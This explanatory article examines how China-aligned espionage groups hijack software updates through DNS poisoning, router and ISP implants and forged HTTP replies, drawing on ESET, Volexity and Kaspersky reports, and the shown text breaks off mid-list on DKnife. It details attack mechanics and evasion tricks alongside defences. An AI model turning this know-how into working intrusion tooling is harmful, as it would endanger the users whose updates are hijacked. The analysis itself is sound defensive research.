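# Hijacking software updates from inside the network: Chinese espionage groups, internet providers and the exposure of AI developers

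## How software updates work and what an interceptor can change

Update hijacking infects a computer through a program that its owner already uses. Most programs check the internet for new versions and install what they find. An attacker who controls part of the network between the program and its maker can answer the request with malware. Security companies have described at least six espionage groups that work this way. They call all six "China-aligned", which means that a group's targets and tools fit Chinese state interests, whoever directs it. The victims include companies, universities and private individuals, mostly in East Asia, with a few in Europe and the United States. AI developers depend on similar channels for their code editors, software packages and model files.

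Such an attacker is called an adversary-in-the-middle (AitM), someone positioned between two computers who can read, redirect or change what passes between them. The attacker may work from a router in the victim's office or from equipment at the internet service provider (ISP), the company whose network carries the victim's traffic. What the attacker can do from there depends mostly on how the updater is designed.

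### One update over plain HTTP

Quillpad, an invented note-taking program, is installed at version 4.1 on a Windows laptop. Once a day its updater, a small background component, checks the maker's server, update.quillpad.example, for a newer version. The updater downloads updates over HTTP, the unencrypted form of the web protocol, and doesn't check signatures.

The laptop first needs the server's numerical address. It queries DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, and the ISP usually supplies the answer. The query and answer normally travel unencrypted, so anyone on the route can tell that the laptop runs Quillpad and can return a false address, a trick known as DNS poisoning. The updater's requests then go to the attacker's own server, the hijacking node, and the attacker no longer needs to interfere with traffic along the route.

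The updater requests the update manifest, a small file containing the newest version number and a download link. An attacker can rewrite both if the file is sent over HTTP. The Slovak security company ESET (2019) recorded a case in Taiwan involving ASUS WebStorage, a cloud storage program. Its updater compared the installed version with the number in the manifest and, if the installed one was older, downloaded whatever the link pointed to. The attackers replaced both values, and the new link led to malware on a compromised Taiwanese government site. Manifest formats vary, but the American security company Volexity found the same logic in all the updaters that the group Evasive Panda abused in 2023. An attacker can also keep reporting the installed version as the newest, so that the program never updates and its known flaws stay unpatched.

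An attacker who left the manifest alone can still swap the file when the updater downloads it. The download link may even use the software maker's real domain. In November 2025 ESET described how the group PlushDaemon hijacked Sogou Pinyin, a popular program for typing Chinese. A false DNS answer sent the updater to the hijacking node, which returned a manifest linking to a file on a genuine Sogou domain. The request for that file also went to the hijacking node, so a list of the domains contacted would have shown only Sogou's.

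Many manifests also contain a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The updater computes the hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the one in the manifest. This check detects a damaged download, but it detects a file substituted by an attacker only if the expected hash reached the laptop by a route the attacker could not alter. Here, the hash came in the same unprotected manifest. In April 2025, ESET published a forged manifest that the group TheWizards had served to Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging program. It contained the attackers' link, a matching hash and an empty signature field. QQ still downloaded the archive and installed its contents.

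Finally, the updater runs the file. Updaters often have administrator rights because they must replace files in folders that ordinary users cannot change, and anything they launch can inherit those rights. Many updaters run without asking the user. In the Taiwanese case, ASUS's own validly signed program created and started the malware.

### The same update over HTTPS

Suppose the maker moves the manifest and the download to HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic and checks the server's identity. When the updater connects, the server presents a TLS certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms that the holder controls update.quillpad.example. The server must also prove that it holds the certificate's secret key. The laptop accepts certificates only from authorities on its built-in list.

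The DNS lookup is as exposed as before, unless the laptop encrypts it too. But a false address now gains the attacker very little, because the hijacking node has no valid certificate for the maker's name and the updater breaks off the connection. If the attacker lets the laptop reach the real server, they can still see the server's address, the size and timing of the transfer, and usually the server's name. That may be enough to tell that an update is under way. The attacker can't read the contents, and changing a single byte makes an integrity check fail, which closes the connection. They can still block the update altogether.

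Some indirect evidence suggests that HTTPS stops real attackers. *WinDealer dealing on the side*, a June 2022 report from the Russian security company Kaspersky, described a group called LuoYu with extraordinary reach inside a Chinese network. LuoYu still specifically targeted plain HTTP sessions, from which Kaspersky inferred that the group may not be able to break HTTPS or force a fallback to HTTP. The ASUS, Sogou and QQ cases are consistent with this inference, since all of them began with an HTTP request.

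HTTPS has to cover the right parts of the exchange. If the manifest travels over HTTP and only the file over HTTPS, an attacker can change the link in the manifest to point to their own server, which can have a valid certificate for its own domain. A manifest fetched over HTTPS can protect a file fetched over HTTP if the manifest contains a strong hash and the updater checks the file against it. Some software skips the certificate check or retries over HTTP when HTTPS fails, and an attacker on the network can make HTTPS fail at will. An attacker who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the maker's domain can also impersonate the maker's server.

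### The same update with a signed file

Code signing lets the updater check whether the file on the server is really the maker's, which HTTPS does not. The maker computes a hash of the installer and signs it with a private key. The updater has the matching public key built in, which can verify signatures but not create them. The updater can therefore check the file regardless of how it arrived.

If Quillpad goes back to plain HTTP but its updater requires the maker's signature, the attacker can again read all the traffic, poison the lookup, announce a fake version 4.2 and link to any file. The updater downloads that file, finds no valid signature from Quillpad's maker and refuses to run it.

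An attacker can still serve an old version with a known security hole, such as a genuine, correctly signed Quillpad 3.0, and label it 4.2 in the manifest. A careful maker therefore also signs the manifest and gives it an expiry date, so that an attacker cannot replay last year's copy.

It also matters whose signature the updater requires. Windows can confirm that a recognised publisher signed a file, but this doesn't prove that the publisher was Quillpad's maker. In July 2018, ESET found a backdoor called Plead, a program for lasting remote control, signed with a stolen certificate that belonged to the router maker D-Link. Plead was used by BlackTech, the group behind the WebStorage attacks. An updater that accepted any valid signature could have accepted Plead.

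### On the path and beside it

The attacker described so far can stop the genuine reply. This requires a position on the path, where the attacker controls equipment that the traffic passes through and can hold back, rewrite or discard that traffic. An attacker beside the path receives only a copy of the traffic, for instance from a tap at a provider, and can add packets but not remove any. MITRE ATT&CK's *Content Injection* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, calls these positions "from the middle" and "from the side".

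An attacker on the side must get a forged reply to the laptop before the real one arrives. When Quillpad's updater sends its HTTP request, the attacker sees the copy and sends a forged reply, and the real server replies too. The laptop accepts whichever reply arrives first and discards the other as a duplicate. An attacker close to the victim has a head start over a distant server, but the forged reply may still often arrive second.

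An attacker who loses most races can still succeed against an automatic updater because, as Kaspersky pointed out, updaters send requests so often that the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the attacker wins one race in twenty and Quillpad checks for updates once a day. If the races are independent, the chance of at least one win in 60 days is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. A person who downloads an installer by hand once a year gives the attacker only one attempt a year.

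An attacker on the network path leaves different traces from one beside it. *TCP Injection Attacks in the Wild* (2016), a study of forged packets in real traffic, illustrates the difference. An attacker on the path alters a packet so that only the altered version reaches the client, while an attacker beside the path adds a forged packet and the client receives both. A defender who records traffic at the victim's end can look for such mismatched pairs, but there will be none if the attacker was on the path. Few victims keep such recordings. Kaspersky's analysts concluded that LuoYu either got forged packets to victims before the real ones arrived or rewrote HTTP traffic in transit, but they could not determine which.

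Encryption and signatures work equally well against an attacker in the network path and one beside it. An attacker beside the path can answer a DNS query before the real reply arrives, but then faces the same certificate check.

### Why spies would rather intercept

Malware can also arrive in an update through a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with the software at its maker or on the update server. HTTPS does not prevent this, because the update comes from the real server. A signature helps only if the attacker does not also have access to the signing key.

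An update intercepted in transit and one altered on the maker's server can look identical to the customer, because in both cases a genuine program contacts a genuine address and receives malware. Between April and July 2026, hackers repeatedly altered configuration files on the update servers of AOMEI, which makes a Windows backup tool, as the company confirmed to Martin and Greig (2026) in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*. The security firm ManageEngine had warned AOMEI in June and, according to ManageEngine, AOMEI first wrongly blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit. ManageEngine's analysis, *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026), found that the attackers restored the authentic content immediately after each change, which lasted only minutes, so a later inspection of the server would have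 found nothing wrong.

Interception can be hard to distinguish from a supply-chain compromise. In April 2023, ESET reported that several legitimate programs had downloaded Evasive Panda's backdoor from legitimate addresses, but its researchers could not tell whether the cause was a supply-chain compromise or interception.

Interception suits espionage because an attacker near the victim can choose targets from the start. An attacker on an update server reaches every customer of the product and must either pick out the few who matter or infect thousands and attract attention. CATCHDNS, a program that Volexity found on a hacked firewall and analyzed, forges both DNS answers and web pages. One setting restricts the forged web replies to requests from a single address, and another caps how many times the program sends them. Known victims are correspondingly few. In January 2024 ESET reported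 that it had detected the implant of a group it named Blackwood on only a small number of systems, in China, Japan and the United Kingdom.

Training users also can't prevent this attack, because an automatic updater gives them no prompt to ignore. In an earlier case, Volexity saw attackers use the same kind of DNS poisoning to show people a pop-up asking them to update their browser, which a wary person could have ignored.

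The software's maker has little evidence of the attack to find. With a false DNS answer, the request never reaches the maker's server. If the interceptor instead sends a forged reply that arrives before the real one, the server logs an ordinary download. ESET knew of no malicious file served by ASUS WebStorage's servers, which was one reason it considered a supply-chain compromise the less likely explanation in that case.

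The drawback of interception is that the attacker needs a foothold on the network route of each victim, or of each victim's provider. A researcher quoted in TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* thought that Evasive Panda had probably first found out which ISP its target used. The groups also use other methods. PlushDaemon mostly intercepts updates, but it first came to public notice in January 2025 for a supply-chain attack on IPany, a South Korean VPN provider, according to The Hacker News (2025).

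### The groups

Security companies name groups independently, so one group can have several names. Each year below is when a report first linked the group to hijacked updates.

| Group | Other names | First reported hijacking updates |
|---|---|---|
| BlackTech | Palmerworm, Circuit Panda | 2019, by ESET |
| LuoYu | SinisterEye, CASCADE PANDA | 2022, by Kaspersky |
| Evasive Panda | StormBamboo, Daggerfly, Bronze Highland | 2023, by ESET; Volexity confirmed interception in 2024 |
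| Blackwood | none in common use | 2024, by ESET |
| TheWizards | none in common use | 2025, by ESET, which had mentioned the group in passing in 2024 |
| PlushDaemon | none in common use | 2025, by ESET |

Public reports of these attacks appear well after the attacks begin. ESET has records of PlushDaemon infecting victims through malicious updates as far back as 2019, six years before the report, and first noticed TheWizards' malware in 2022. The practice is older than the table suggests. In 2016, according to ESET, the Chinese company Tencent described a forerunner of Blackwood's implant that already arrived as a fake software update.

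Five of the six rows also rely first on the work of one company, ESET, which sees mainly the computers that run its own products. The list is certainly incomplete. In its report for April to September 2025, ESET counted ten active China-aligned groups that hijack updates. It added another name in autumn 2026, when it reported that a group it calls SlippyNunchucks had used a toolset named DarkVigil against Chinese speakers in Sri Lanka. Duggan (2026), in *A Chinese-Aligned Group Hijacked Sogou Input Method's Update Check Over Plain HTTP*, relayed ESET's finding that DarkVigil had arrived through Sogou's typing program, whose update check still used plain HTTP. Sogou fixed the problem in version 16.10.

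## Redirecting updates with false DNS answers

Computers usually send DNS queries to a resolver, a server normally run by the ISP, which finds the address and keeps a copy for later queries. An ordinary DNS reply contains no proof of who sent it. The computer accepts the first reply that repeats its query and matches the query's short identification number and the port it was sent from. An attacker who can see the query can copy all of these into a false reply.

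A false answer can come from the resolver itself, from a device that the query passes through, or from a rogue resolver that someone has entered in the router's settings. IntelFusions' *Router DNS hijacks hit up to 700,000 Chinese IPs a day* (2026) describes large-scale use of rogue resolvers in China that year. Attackers changed the DNS settings of home routers that had weak passwords, which sent people who typed a legitimate site's address to gambling, pornography or phishing pages. Victims notice such redirects. The espionage groups' attacks are harder to notice because they falsify the answers for only a few names, mostly ones that programs look up by themselves, and the rest of the victim's internet works as usual.

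### Evasive Panda at an internet provider

In mid-2023 Volexity responded to several incidents in which Evasive Panda's malware had infected Macs and Windows computers. Its investigators first suspected one victim's firewall, but eventually traced the infection to false DNS answers from that victim's ISP. When programs looked up the domain names they use to check for updates, these answers directed them to a server in Hong Kong.

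Volexity described the next steps using the example of 5KPlayer, a media player with a component called YoutubeDL:

1. Each time the user starts 5KPlayer, it requests YoutubeDL's update manifest, a text file, over HTTP.
2. Because of the false DNS answer, this request went to the Hong Kong server, which returned a forged manifest announcing a new version.
3. 5KPlayer downloaded the package from the attackers' server and ran it. The package was YoutubeDL with malicious code inserted in the middle of one of its files.
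4. The inserted code downloaded what looked like a PNG image. On a Mac the image contained a backdoor called MACMA, and on Windows one called MgBot, which Volexity calls POCOSTICK.

The attackers also used false DNS answers after the infection. They falsified the answers for the names of legitimate servers and had the malware contact those names for instructions, so its traffic appeared to go to a harmless destination.

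The attackers targeted at least six products, including 5KPlayer. Paul Rascagneres, a co-author of the research, told TechRepublic that the others included Quick Heal, Sogou, Rainmeter, Partition Wizard and Corel. These products have little in common beyond their insecure updates. Once attackers control the DNS answers, they need only one more false answer, a forged manifest in the right format and a doctored package to target another product.

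Volexity never found the tool that changed the answers at the ISP, but it thought that CATCHDNS, the program from the hacked firewall, would have been suitable. Its report attributes CATCHDNS to Evasive Panda in one place and to DriftingBamboo, a possibly related group, in another. CATCHDNS inspects copies of the packets passing through a device. When a DNS question contains a domain on its list, it builds a reply with the attackers' address and sends it to the computer. The published analysis doesn't suggest that CATCHDNS blocks the original question. If it doesn't, the true answer also arrives, but after the false one, and CATCHDNS behaves like an attacker beside the path even though it runs on a device in the path.

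### PlushDaemon's router implant

PlushDaemon's tool stops DNS queries from reaching the server they were sent to. In 2024 ESET noticed that a file on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, contained two domain names belonging to the group. The file was a network implant for MIPS processors, which are common in routers. Its developers had called it "dns_cheat_v2", and ESET named it EdgeStepper. The attackers probably install it through a flaw in the router's software or a weak or default administrator password. ESET believes that they install other components alongside it, but has no samples of them.

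EdgeStepper diverts every ordinary DNS query that reaches the router, checks that it is well formed and forwards it to a server run by the attackers, the DNS node. It then passes the node's reply back to the computer. If the name in the query is related to software updates, the DNS node replies with the address of the hijacking node. Sometimes one server does both jobs and replies with its own address. Other names presumably get their true addresses, because otherwise people on the network would soon notice a problem.

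Because the attackers choose the names on their own server, they can target a new program without changing anything on the router. For the same reason, a researcher who recovers EdgeStepper can't tell from it which programs are at risk, whereas CATCHDNS keeps its list of domains in its own configuration. The DNS node also receives every name that anyone on the network looks up in the ordinary way, which would give the attackers a good idea of the software in use there.

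ESET studied the attack most closely in Sogou Pinyin, where the hijacked update installs a small downloader called LittleDaemon. LittleDaemon checks whether PlushDaemon's backdoor, SlowStepper, is already running. If not, it requests a second downloader, DaemonicLogistics, over plain HTTP, decrypts it and runs it in memory. LittleDaemon can send this request to a genuine Sogou or Baidu domain, or to a fixed IP address. If it uses a domain, EdgeStepper's false DNS answers redirect the request to the hijacking node.

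DaemonicLogistics then also contacts the Sogou domain, sending the operating system version and the hardware address of the computer's network adapter, or a random value if it can't find the address. The server replies with HTTP status codes, the numbers web servers normally use to report whether a request succeeded, and DaemonicLogistics treats them as commands. Codes 200 and 202 make it download SlowStepper, while code 207 makes it do so only if 360 Total Security, an anti-malware program, isn't running. In ESET's tests, the server sent 207 and, after another request, 202. DaemonicLogistics then downloaded SlowStepper in two files disguised as a ZIP archive and a GIF image, and launched it.

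Except for requests to LittleDaemon's fixed address, each request in this chain goes to a domain name that belongs to a real company, so the attackers have to keep giving false DNS answers until the last file arrives. If the owner took the laptop to an uncompromised network halfway through, the remaining requests would go to the real Sogou servers, which presumably don't have the files.

Evasive Panda had also abused Sogou, according to Rascagneres's list, and in July 2026 SlippyNunchucks became at least the third group to do so. The Hacker News' *China-Aligned Hackers Hijack Sogou Input Method DNS Requests to Deploy DarkVigil Backdoor* (2026) describes the attack. The attackers hijacked a request for a configuration file used to promote branded vocabulary in the typing program. False DNS answers sent the request to one of two servers, which returned a configuration telling a Sogou component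 to download a legitimate Adobe program and a malicious library. When the Adobe program started, it loaded the library, which contained the DarkVigil backdoor. An attacker can use any background request that ends with the program downloading and running a file, even if the program's maker doesn't think of it as an update.

SlippyNunchucks had previously spread DarkVigil through a supply-chain compromise of QuickFox, a VPN program. The group moved to Sogou three days after QuickFox released a clean version. This quick change suggests that the group already had a way to falsify DNS answers, though it could instead have bought or borrowed one.

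### An image from dictionary.com

Kaspersky's *Evasive Panda APT poisons DNS requests to deliver MgBot*, published in December 2025, covers attacks between November 2022 and November 2024 on victims in Turkey, China and India. It contains good evidence of false DNS answers but much weaker evidence that they were used to hijack the updates.

The malware arrived in a file named as an update for SohuVA, a Chinese video-streaming program. Kaspersky thought a false DNS answer for a Sohu domain might have led the real updater to this file. This was an "educated guess", because Kaspersky didn't know what had triggered the update. In other attacks the group used fake updaters for iQIYI Video, IObit Smart Defrag and Tencent QQ. A legitimate iQIYI service ran the fake iQIYI updater from the program's own folder. Kaspersky had no reliable information on how the first piece of malware reached the victims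 in any of these cases.

Kaspersky did find false DNS answers later in the attack. The fake SohuVA update contained only a loader, a small program that fetches and starts other malware. The loader requested an image over HTTP from dictionary.com, a genuine website, but the false answers sent the request to the attackers' servers, which returned encrypted code disguised as a PNG file. The request also contained the computer's Windows version, which Kaspersky suspects the server used to choose a suitable payload. After several more stages, the malware injected MgBot into an ordinary Windows process.

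The malware tied some of these stages to a single computer using the Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows function that encrypts data so that it can normally be decrypted only on the same machine. In one stage, the malware encrypted the payload with the RC5 cipher, encrypted the RC5 key with DPAPI, and stored the encrypted key in front of the payload in the same file. The malware could therefore decrypt the payload on the victim's computer, but an analyst who copied the file to another machine could not. The stored file also differed from one victim to the next, so security software couldn't recognise it by comparing it with a known copy.

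The malware does this on the victim's computer after the download, so machine-specific files don't prove that the attackers prepared a separate payload for each victim. Kaspersky regarded the technique as a way to evade detection and analysis. It had some success, since the researchers couldn't retrieve one of the stages from the attackers' server and had to infer part of what it did from the next stage.

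Volexity and Kaspersky may have seen parts of the same operation. The dates overlap, and Kaspersky's list of interception servers includes the Hong Kong address from the ISP case. Two companies finding false answers from the same group strengthens the finding, but counting them as two unrelated campaigns would be a mistake.

### Choosing who gets the malware

A DNS query contains a domain name but very little information about who sent it. The resolver receives the query from an IP address, which a whole office may share. The attackers therefore have to narrow down their victims by other means, and the point at which they could do so differed across the three campaigns.

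PlushDaemon compromises a router that its target is likely to use, so anyone else behind that router who has one of the listed programs could receive the same false answer. The attackers may accept this in a small office, but less readily in a hotel or a university. ESET thinks the hijacking node probably identifies each machine by the hardware address that DaemonicLogistics sends, which would still let the attackers withhold the backdoor from computers that don't interest them.

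Volexity reported that Evasive Panda poisoned DNS answers for "target organizations" at an ISP, but CATCHDNS as analysed can't limit false answers to chosen targets. It sends them to everyone whose query passes through the device, which at an ISP could include many other customers, because its single-address setting doesn't apply to false answers. If the group did use CATCHDNS at the ISP, it must have used a modified version, placed it on equipment serving few customers, or accepted that other customers would get false answers too. In the last case, the Hong Kong server could have sent malware only to requests from the targets' addresses.

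In the dictionary.com attacks, the false address varied with the victim's location and ISP. This could mean that the attackers chose their victims carefully. A simpler explanation is that they had footholds in several networks, each pointing victims to a different server. Kaspersky considered both compromised ISPs and compromised routers or firewalls at the victims' end, but could not tell which the attackers had used.

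### What investigators can still find

Visits to Sogou, Baidu or dictionary.com look harmless in a log of domain names, so a defender also needs to record the IP address in each DNS answer. Even the address may not look suspicious, because PlushDaemon rented its nodes from Alibaba's cloud business, where a defender might well expect to find a Chinese program's servers.

Old addresses are more useful. ESET saw one PlushDaemon server deliver malicious updates in 2021 and 2022, and a test domain in EdgeStepper still pointed to it when ESET published its report in November 2025. Once a security company publishes such addresses, organisations that keep DNS records for several years can search for them. CATCHDNS may also leave a clue in a full recording of the traffic, which would contain two different answers to one query if the true answer does arrive after the false one. EdgeStepper wouldn't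 leave this clue, because the original query never reaches the resolver.

A router's settings page may not show any sign of EdgeStepper, which redirects traffic inside the router and doesn't need to change the DNS resolver listed there. In the Chinese home-router attacks, the settings did show the rogue resolver's address, and the authorities advised people to look for it, IntelFusions reported. Querying a public resolver doesn't help either if the query is unencrypted, because EdgeStepper diverts it whichever resolver the user has chosen. To detect false answers, the user has to compare them with answers obtained from another network or over an encrypted connection. An investigator who examines the router could find the implant, its encrypted configuration file and two added traffic rules, but EdgeStepper removes the rules when it shuts down.

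CATCHDNS leaves even less behind. When it starts, it writes its configuration to disk, loads it into memory and deletes the file. Volexity obtained the configurations only by copying the files before CATCHDNS deleted them. At the ISP, the false answers stopped while staff were restarting equipment and taking parts of it offline, and nobody could then tell which device was responsible.

The early stages tend to disappear from infected computers. Some versions of LittleDaemon delete themselves, DaemonicLogistics runs only in memory, and Evasive Panda's loader deletes one of its encrypted files after reading it. This leaves investigators with the backdoor and few clues about how it arrived, which helps explain why Volexity took some time to suspect DNS. Some of the computers in Kaspersky's report remained infected for more than a year.

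### Where false answers stop working

An updater that checks the server's certificate or the maker's signature normally defeats a false DNS answer. Evasive Panda seems to have chosen programs that lacked these protections. Volexity found that it targeted software that used insecure methods such as HTTP and didn't properly check the signatures of installers. According to The Hacker News, Tencent fixed Sogou by moving the vulnerable requests to HTTPS in a version released on 29 October 2026.

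These checks protect the updater's own requests, but they don't prevent the later use of DNS poisoning by malware already on the computer. The attackers wrote the loader that contacted dictionary.com, and they had no reason to make it require a certificate.

DNS answers can also be protected. IMDA's *StormBamboo uses Internet Service Providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, recommends DNSSEC, a system in which the owner of a domain signs its DNS records. A forged address then fails the check, if the software maker has signed its domain and the computer or its resolver checks the signature. Most computers leave this to the resolver, so they would still accept a false answer from a compromised resolver or from a router like PlushDaemon's. The advisory also suggests sending DNS queries from random ports. This makes forgery harder for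 a distant attacker who has to guess the port number, but not for one who can read the query.

Encrypted DNS would have evaded both of the tools that researchers have analysed, EdgeStepper and CATCHDNS, because they look for DNS queries only on the standard unencrypted channel. But encryption helps only if the computer sends its queries to a trustworthy resolver. If the ISP's own resolver is compromised, the victim will still receive false answers over the encrypted connection. An attacker on the router can also block encrypted DNS and hope that the computer falls back to unencrypted DNS.

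An updater that uses plain HTTP remains exposed even when it has the correct address, because a tool such as CATCHDNS can answer the web request itself.

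## Answering update requests inside unencrypted traffic

An attacker who answers web requests directly does not need to tamper with DNS. The updater sends its request to the maker's real server, and the attacker replies in the server's place. The reply can be a forged manifest, the malware itself, or a redirect, which is a standard web response that sends the updater to a different address for its file.

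DNS records are little help to an investigator here, because every address in them is correct. If the attacker sends the malware directly, the connection records also look normal, showing a program downloading a file from its own maker.

### Blackwood's malware from genuine addresses

The clearest case is NSPX30, an implant that ESET attributed to Blackwood in January 2024. ESET found it in 2020 on a computer in China where Evasive Panda, LuoYu and a third group were all trying to install their tools. Some of the suspicious files belonged to none of these groups, and ESET traced them to NSPX30.

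Data from ESET's customers showed that the infections began when legitimate programs tried to download updates over HTTP. The programs included Tencent QQ, Sogou Pinyin and WPS Office, a Chinese office suite. In one case first seen in October 2021, Tencent's own download program requested a file from a QQ domain, which resolved to an address on China Telecom's network. In other cases, DNS history linked the addresses to legitimate software companies. ESET had recorded up to millions of connections to some of these addresses and had seen genuine software downloaded from them, a history that a server rented by an attacker would be unlikely to have.

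ESET therefore found no sign of DNS redirection. Attackers who had broken into the software makers' servers could have left the same records, but a break-in wouldn't explain why NSPX30, once installed, depends on someone intercepting its traffic.

ESET never found the interception tool, but suspected a network implant, probably on a router or gateway in the victim's network, that recognises update requests and replies with NSPX30's first component. That component could arrive as a program, a library or a ZIP archive. Facundo Muñoz, the ESET researcher who discovered NSPX30, said the implant theory was speculation, based partly on his experience with other China-aligned groups.

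Once the updater has loaded the first component, that component writes files to disk and starts a genuine part of Rising Antivirus, a Chinese security product, which loads a malicious library. An installer then obtains administrator rights and registers a loader with the Windows networking system, so that Windows loads it into any program that uses the network. The loader starts a component that ESET calls the orchestrator, which deletes the original file. The orchestrator still has to download a backdoor, which it cannot do without the interceptor.

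ESET also saw the attackers try to reinfect computers they had lost access to. If the interception tool is on a router, cleaning the computer doesn't remove it, and the next unencrypted update check gives the attackers another chance.

### Commands and stolen data by way of Baidu

Most backdoors contact the attackers' own command server, and defenders can block its address once they know it. NSPX30 instead contacts addresses belonging to Baidu, the Chinese search company, and the attackers intercept its traffic on the way.

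The orchestrator sends a web request to Baidu's site. The request identifies the browser as Internet Explorer on Windows 98, and the path after the site's name contains information about the malware and the infected computer. Baidu has no such page, so its real server returns a "not found" error. On a network where the attackers can intercept the request, the reply contains the encrypted backdoor. The orchestrator checks the reply, saves the encrypted part, decrypts it and runs it in memory. The backdoor later downloads additional spying modules in much the same way.

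According to ESET, the interceptor would only need to look for requests to Baidu with that old browser name and read the path to decide which file to return. Hardly anyone still browsed the web on Windows 98 by 2020, so defenders who log their organisation's web traffic could also search for that browser name.

The backdoor sends stolen data in packets that look like DNS queries for microsoft.com, with the data added to them. It sends the first packet to a Baidu-owned address, the next to the following address, and so on. The first address had no DNS service when ESET checked, but the backdoor doesn't need an answer. Baidu's public DNS service uses the same block of addresses, so a DNS query to that block doesn't look out of place. ESET believes the interceptor recognises the packets by a combination of features, including a fixed identification number and the extra data, and forwards them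 to the attackers' server.

The same packets probably help the attackers send commands. The backdoor listens for commands on a port that Windows chooses, so the attackers need to learn the port number. ESET thinks they get it from the false DNS queries, which the backdoor sends from that port. Routers and firewalls often block unexpected incoming traffic, but many let in replies from an address that a computer has just contacted. Commands forged to look like replies from Baidu could therefore probably get through.

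The evidence that the attackers delivered malware this way is stronger than the evidence that they received stolen data this way. ESET saw the orchestrator obtain the backdoor on computers in Japan and the United Kingdom, and the British victim then received two modules. Baidu's real server would have returned errors, so someone must have been answering in its place. ESET didn't report seeing stolen data reach the attackers, but assumed that it did because the rest of the operation worked.

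As with PlushDaemon's downloads, all this stops working if the victim takes the laptop to a network that the attackers can't intercept. But the backdoor stays on the disk, so the attackers could regain contact when the laptop returns. An analyst who runs NSPX30 in a laboratory would likewise receive only errors from Baidu.

### From Project Wood to NSPX30

ESET traced NSPX30 back to a small backdoor that it named Project Wood, whose oldest known sample has a compilation date of 9 January 2005. Project Wood recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and collected information about the computer and its network. A 2011 paper from the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, described its use against a political figure from Hong Kong. The attackers sent the backdoor by email, so at least in that case they didn't rely on interception.

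Developers reused Project Wood's code in several implants, including one they named DCM in 2008. The Chinese antivirus company Jiangmin described DCM in 2012, and Tencent described a more advanced version in 2016 under the name Dark Specter. By then, attackers were delivering DCM through intercepted updates, and it hid stolen data in DNS requests to legitimate servers. ESET last saw DCM in an attack in 2018.

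The oldest NSPX30 sample ESET found has a compilation date of 6 June 2018. Its developers had split DCM's code into smaller components that run in two stages and rely completely on interception. This change makes sense only if they expected to keep intercepting a victim's traffic for as long as they spied on that victim.

A compiler writes the compilation date into a program, but anyone can change it afterwards, so ESET looked for other evidence of when Project Wood was built. The compilation dates of its loader and backdoor are 17 seconds apart, which is plausible for two parts of one project. The attackers had compressed a related file with a 2003 version of a packing tool, and the files contain traces of a Microsoft compiler released in 1998. ESET thought it unlikely that the attackers had falsified all of this.

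But developers can keep using old tools for years. Given the packing tool used, the compressed file can't be older than 2003, but it could be later than 2005. The SANS paper shows that Project Wood existed by September 2011. The exact date in January 2005 is plausible but unproven. Jiangmin's report likewise shows that DCM existed by 2012, but ESET published no similar checks for the 2008 date or for NSPX30's compilation date.

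Different people may have used the old code over the years. In 2014 the German security company G DATA described a campaign that used a variant of Project Wood, and researchers have since attributed that campaign to a different group, Gelsemium. ESET described its timeline as an incomplete picture of work by an unknown number of attackers, and says only that Blackwood has been active since at least 2018.

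### WinDealer's random addresses

LuoYu's WinDealer is separate evidence that attackers use interception to control malware after an infection. *Malware WinDealer used by LuoYu Attack Group* (2021), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes it as a program that collects information from a computer and sends it to a command server. In the latest sample Kaspersky had found in 2020, WinDealer no longer contained a fixed server address.

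Kaspersky investigated one infection that began with a signed program from 2012. The program checked a fixed HTTP address for an installer of PPTV, a Chinese video service. The installer at that address was harmless, but in rare cases a computer received WinDealer instead. Chinese-speaking users had already complained on message boards about malware with the same file name, in enough detail for Kaspersky to confirm that it was WinDealer.

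After infecting a computer, WinDealer tries to contact an address chosen at random from two blocks that belong to China Telecom, one in Tibet and one in Guizhou province. Kaspersky put the number of addresses at 48,000, but the blocks it lists contain about 393,000, so perhaps WinDealer can choose only some of them. Even 48,000 is far too many for ordinary command servers. If the attackers controlled 100 of those 48,000 addresses, WinDealer would reach one about once in 480 attempts. Trying once a minute, it would get through about three times a day.

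Attackers who can intercept traffic to these blocks don't need to control any of the addresses. WinDealer sends its packets to one of two fixed port numbers and starts each with the same eight bytes, which makes them easy to pick out even on a busy network. It encrypts the contents with a key it generates, then sends the attackers that key, encrypted with a public key built into the malware. Others on the route can recognise the packets but can't read them without the attackers' private key.

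Random addresses may also make it easier for the attackers to reply. Most of these addresses probably have no service that would answer WinDealer, so a forged reply is usually the only one. NSPX30's web requests, by contrast, go to a working Baidu server, so Blackwood has to block the server's reply or deliver its own first.

Kaspersky also received a WinDealer sample that requests a page from "www.microsoftcom", without the second dot. No such domain can exist, yet the malware expects a reply in a particular format. Kaspersky inferred that LuoYu could also answer DNS queries for nonexistent names, which would mean the group combined false DNS answers with forged replies. A separate downloader repeatedly requests a Windows program from Baidu's site, where the real server returns an error. This is weaker evidence because Kaspersky could link the downloader to LuoYu only weakly, through an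 unusual browser name, "BBB", that WinDealer also uses.

Kaspersky didn't find the interception equipment and presented its list of LuoYu's abilities as speculation, but interception is still a much better explanation than control of tens of thousands of addresses. The US National Security Agency's QUANTUM programme, which became public in 2014, had already shown that an intelligence service could send forged replies from inside a network.

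LuoYu was still hijacking updates in 2025. ESET found that the group mostly exploited outdated update methods in Chinese programs, including Sogou Pinyin, 360 Total Security, Taobao and Youdao. In some cases, though, the attackers seemed to have replaced a program file in transit, so ESET concluded that they weren't limited to a fixed set of updaters. Replacing the file takes less preparation than forging a manifest for a particular updater, and it could also work on an installer that someone downloads by hand over HTTP.

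### DKnife, an interception toolkit for gateways

*Knife Cutting the Edge*, published in February 2026 by Talos, the security research group at the network equipment company Cisco, describes a set of interception tools much more extensive than CATCHDNS. The set, called DKnife, consists of seven Linux programs for routers and other gateway devices. Talos found it while looking for samples of a backdoor called DarkNimbus. A program that contacted DarkNimbus's command server also downloaded an archive containing DKnife. Dates in the files suggest that attackers had used DKnife since at least 2019, and its command servers were still active in January 2026.

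DKnife hijacks an Android app's update in four steps:

1. The app requests its update manifest. DKnife's main component, which inspects the contents of traffic passing through the gateway, recognises the request.
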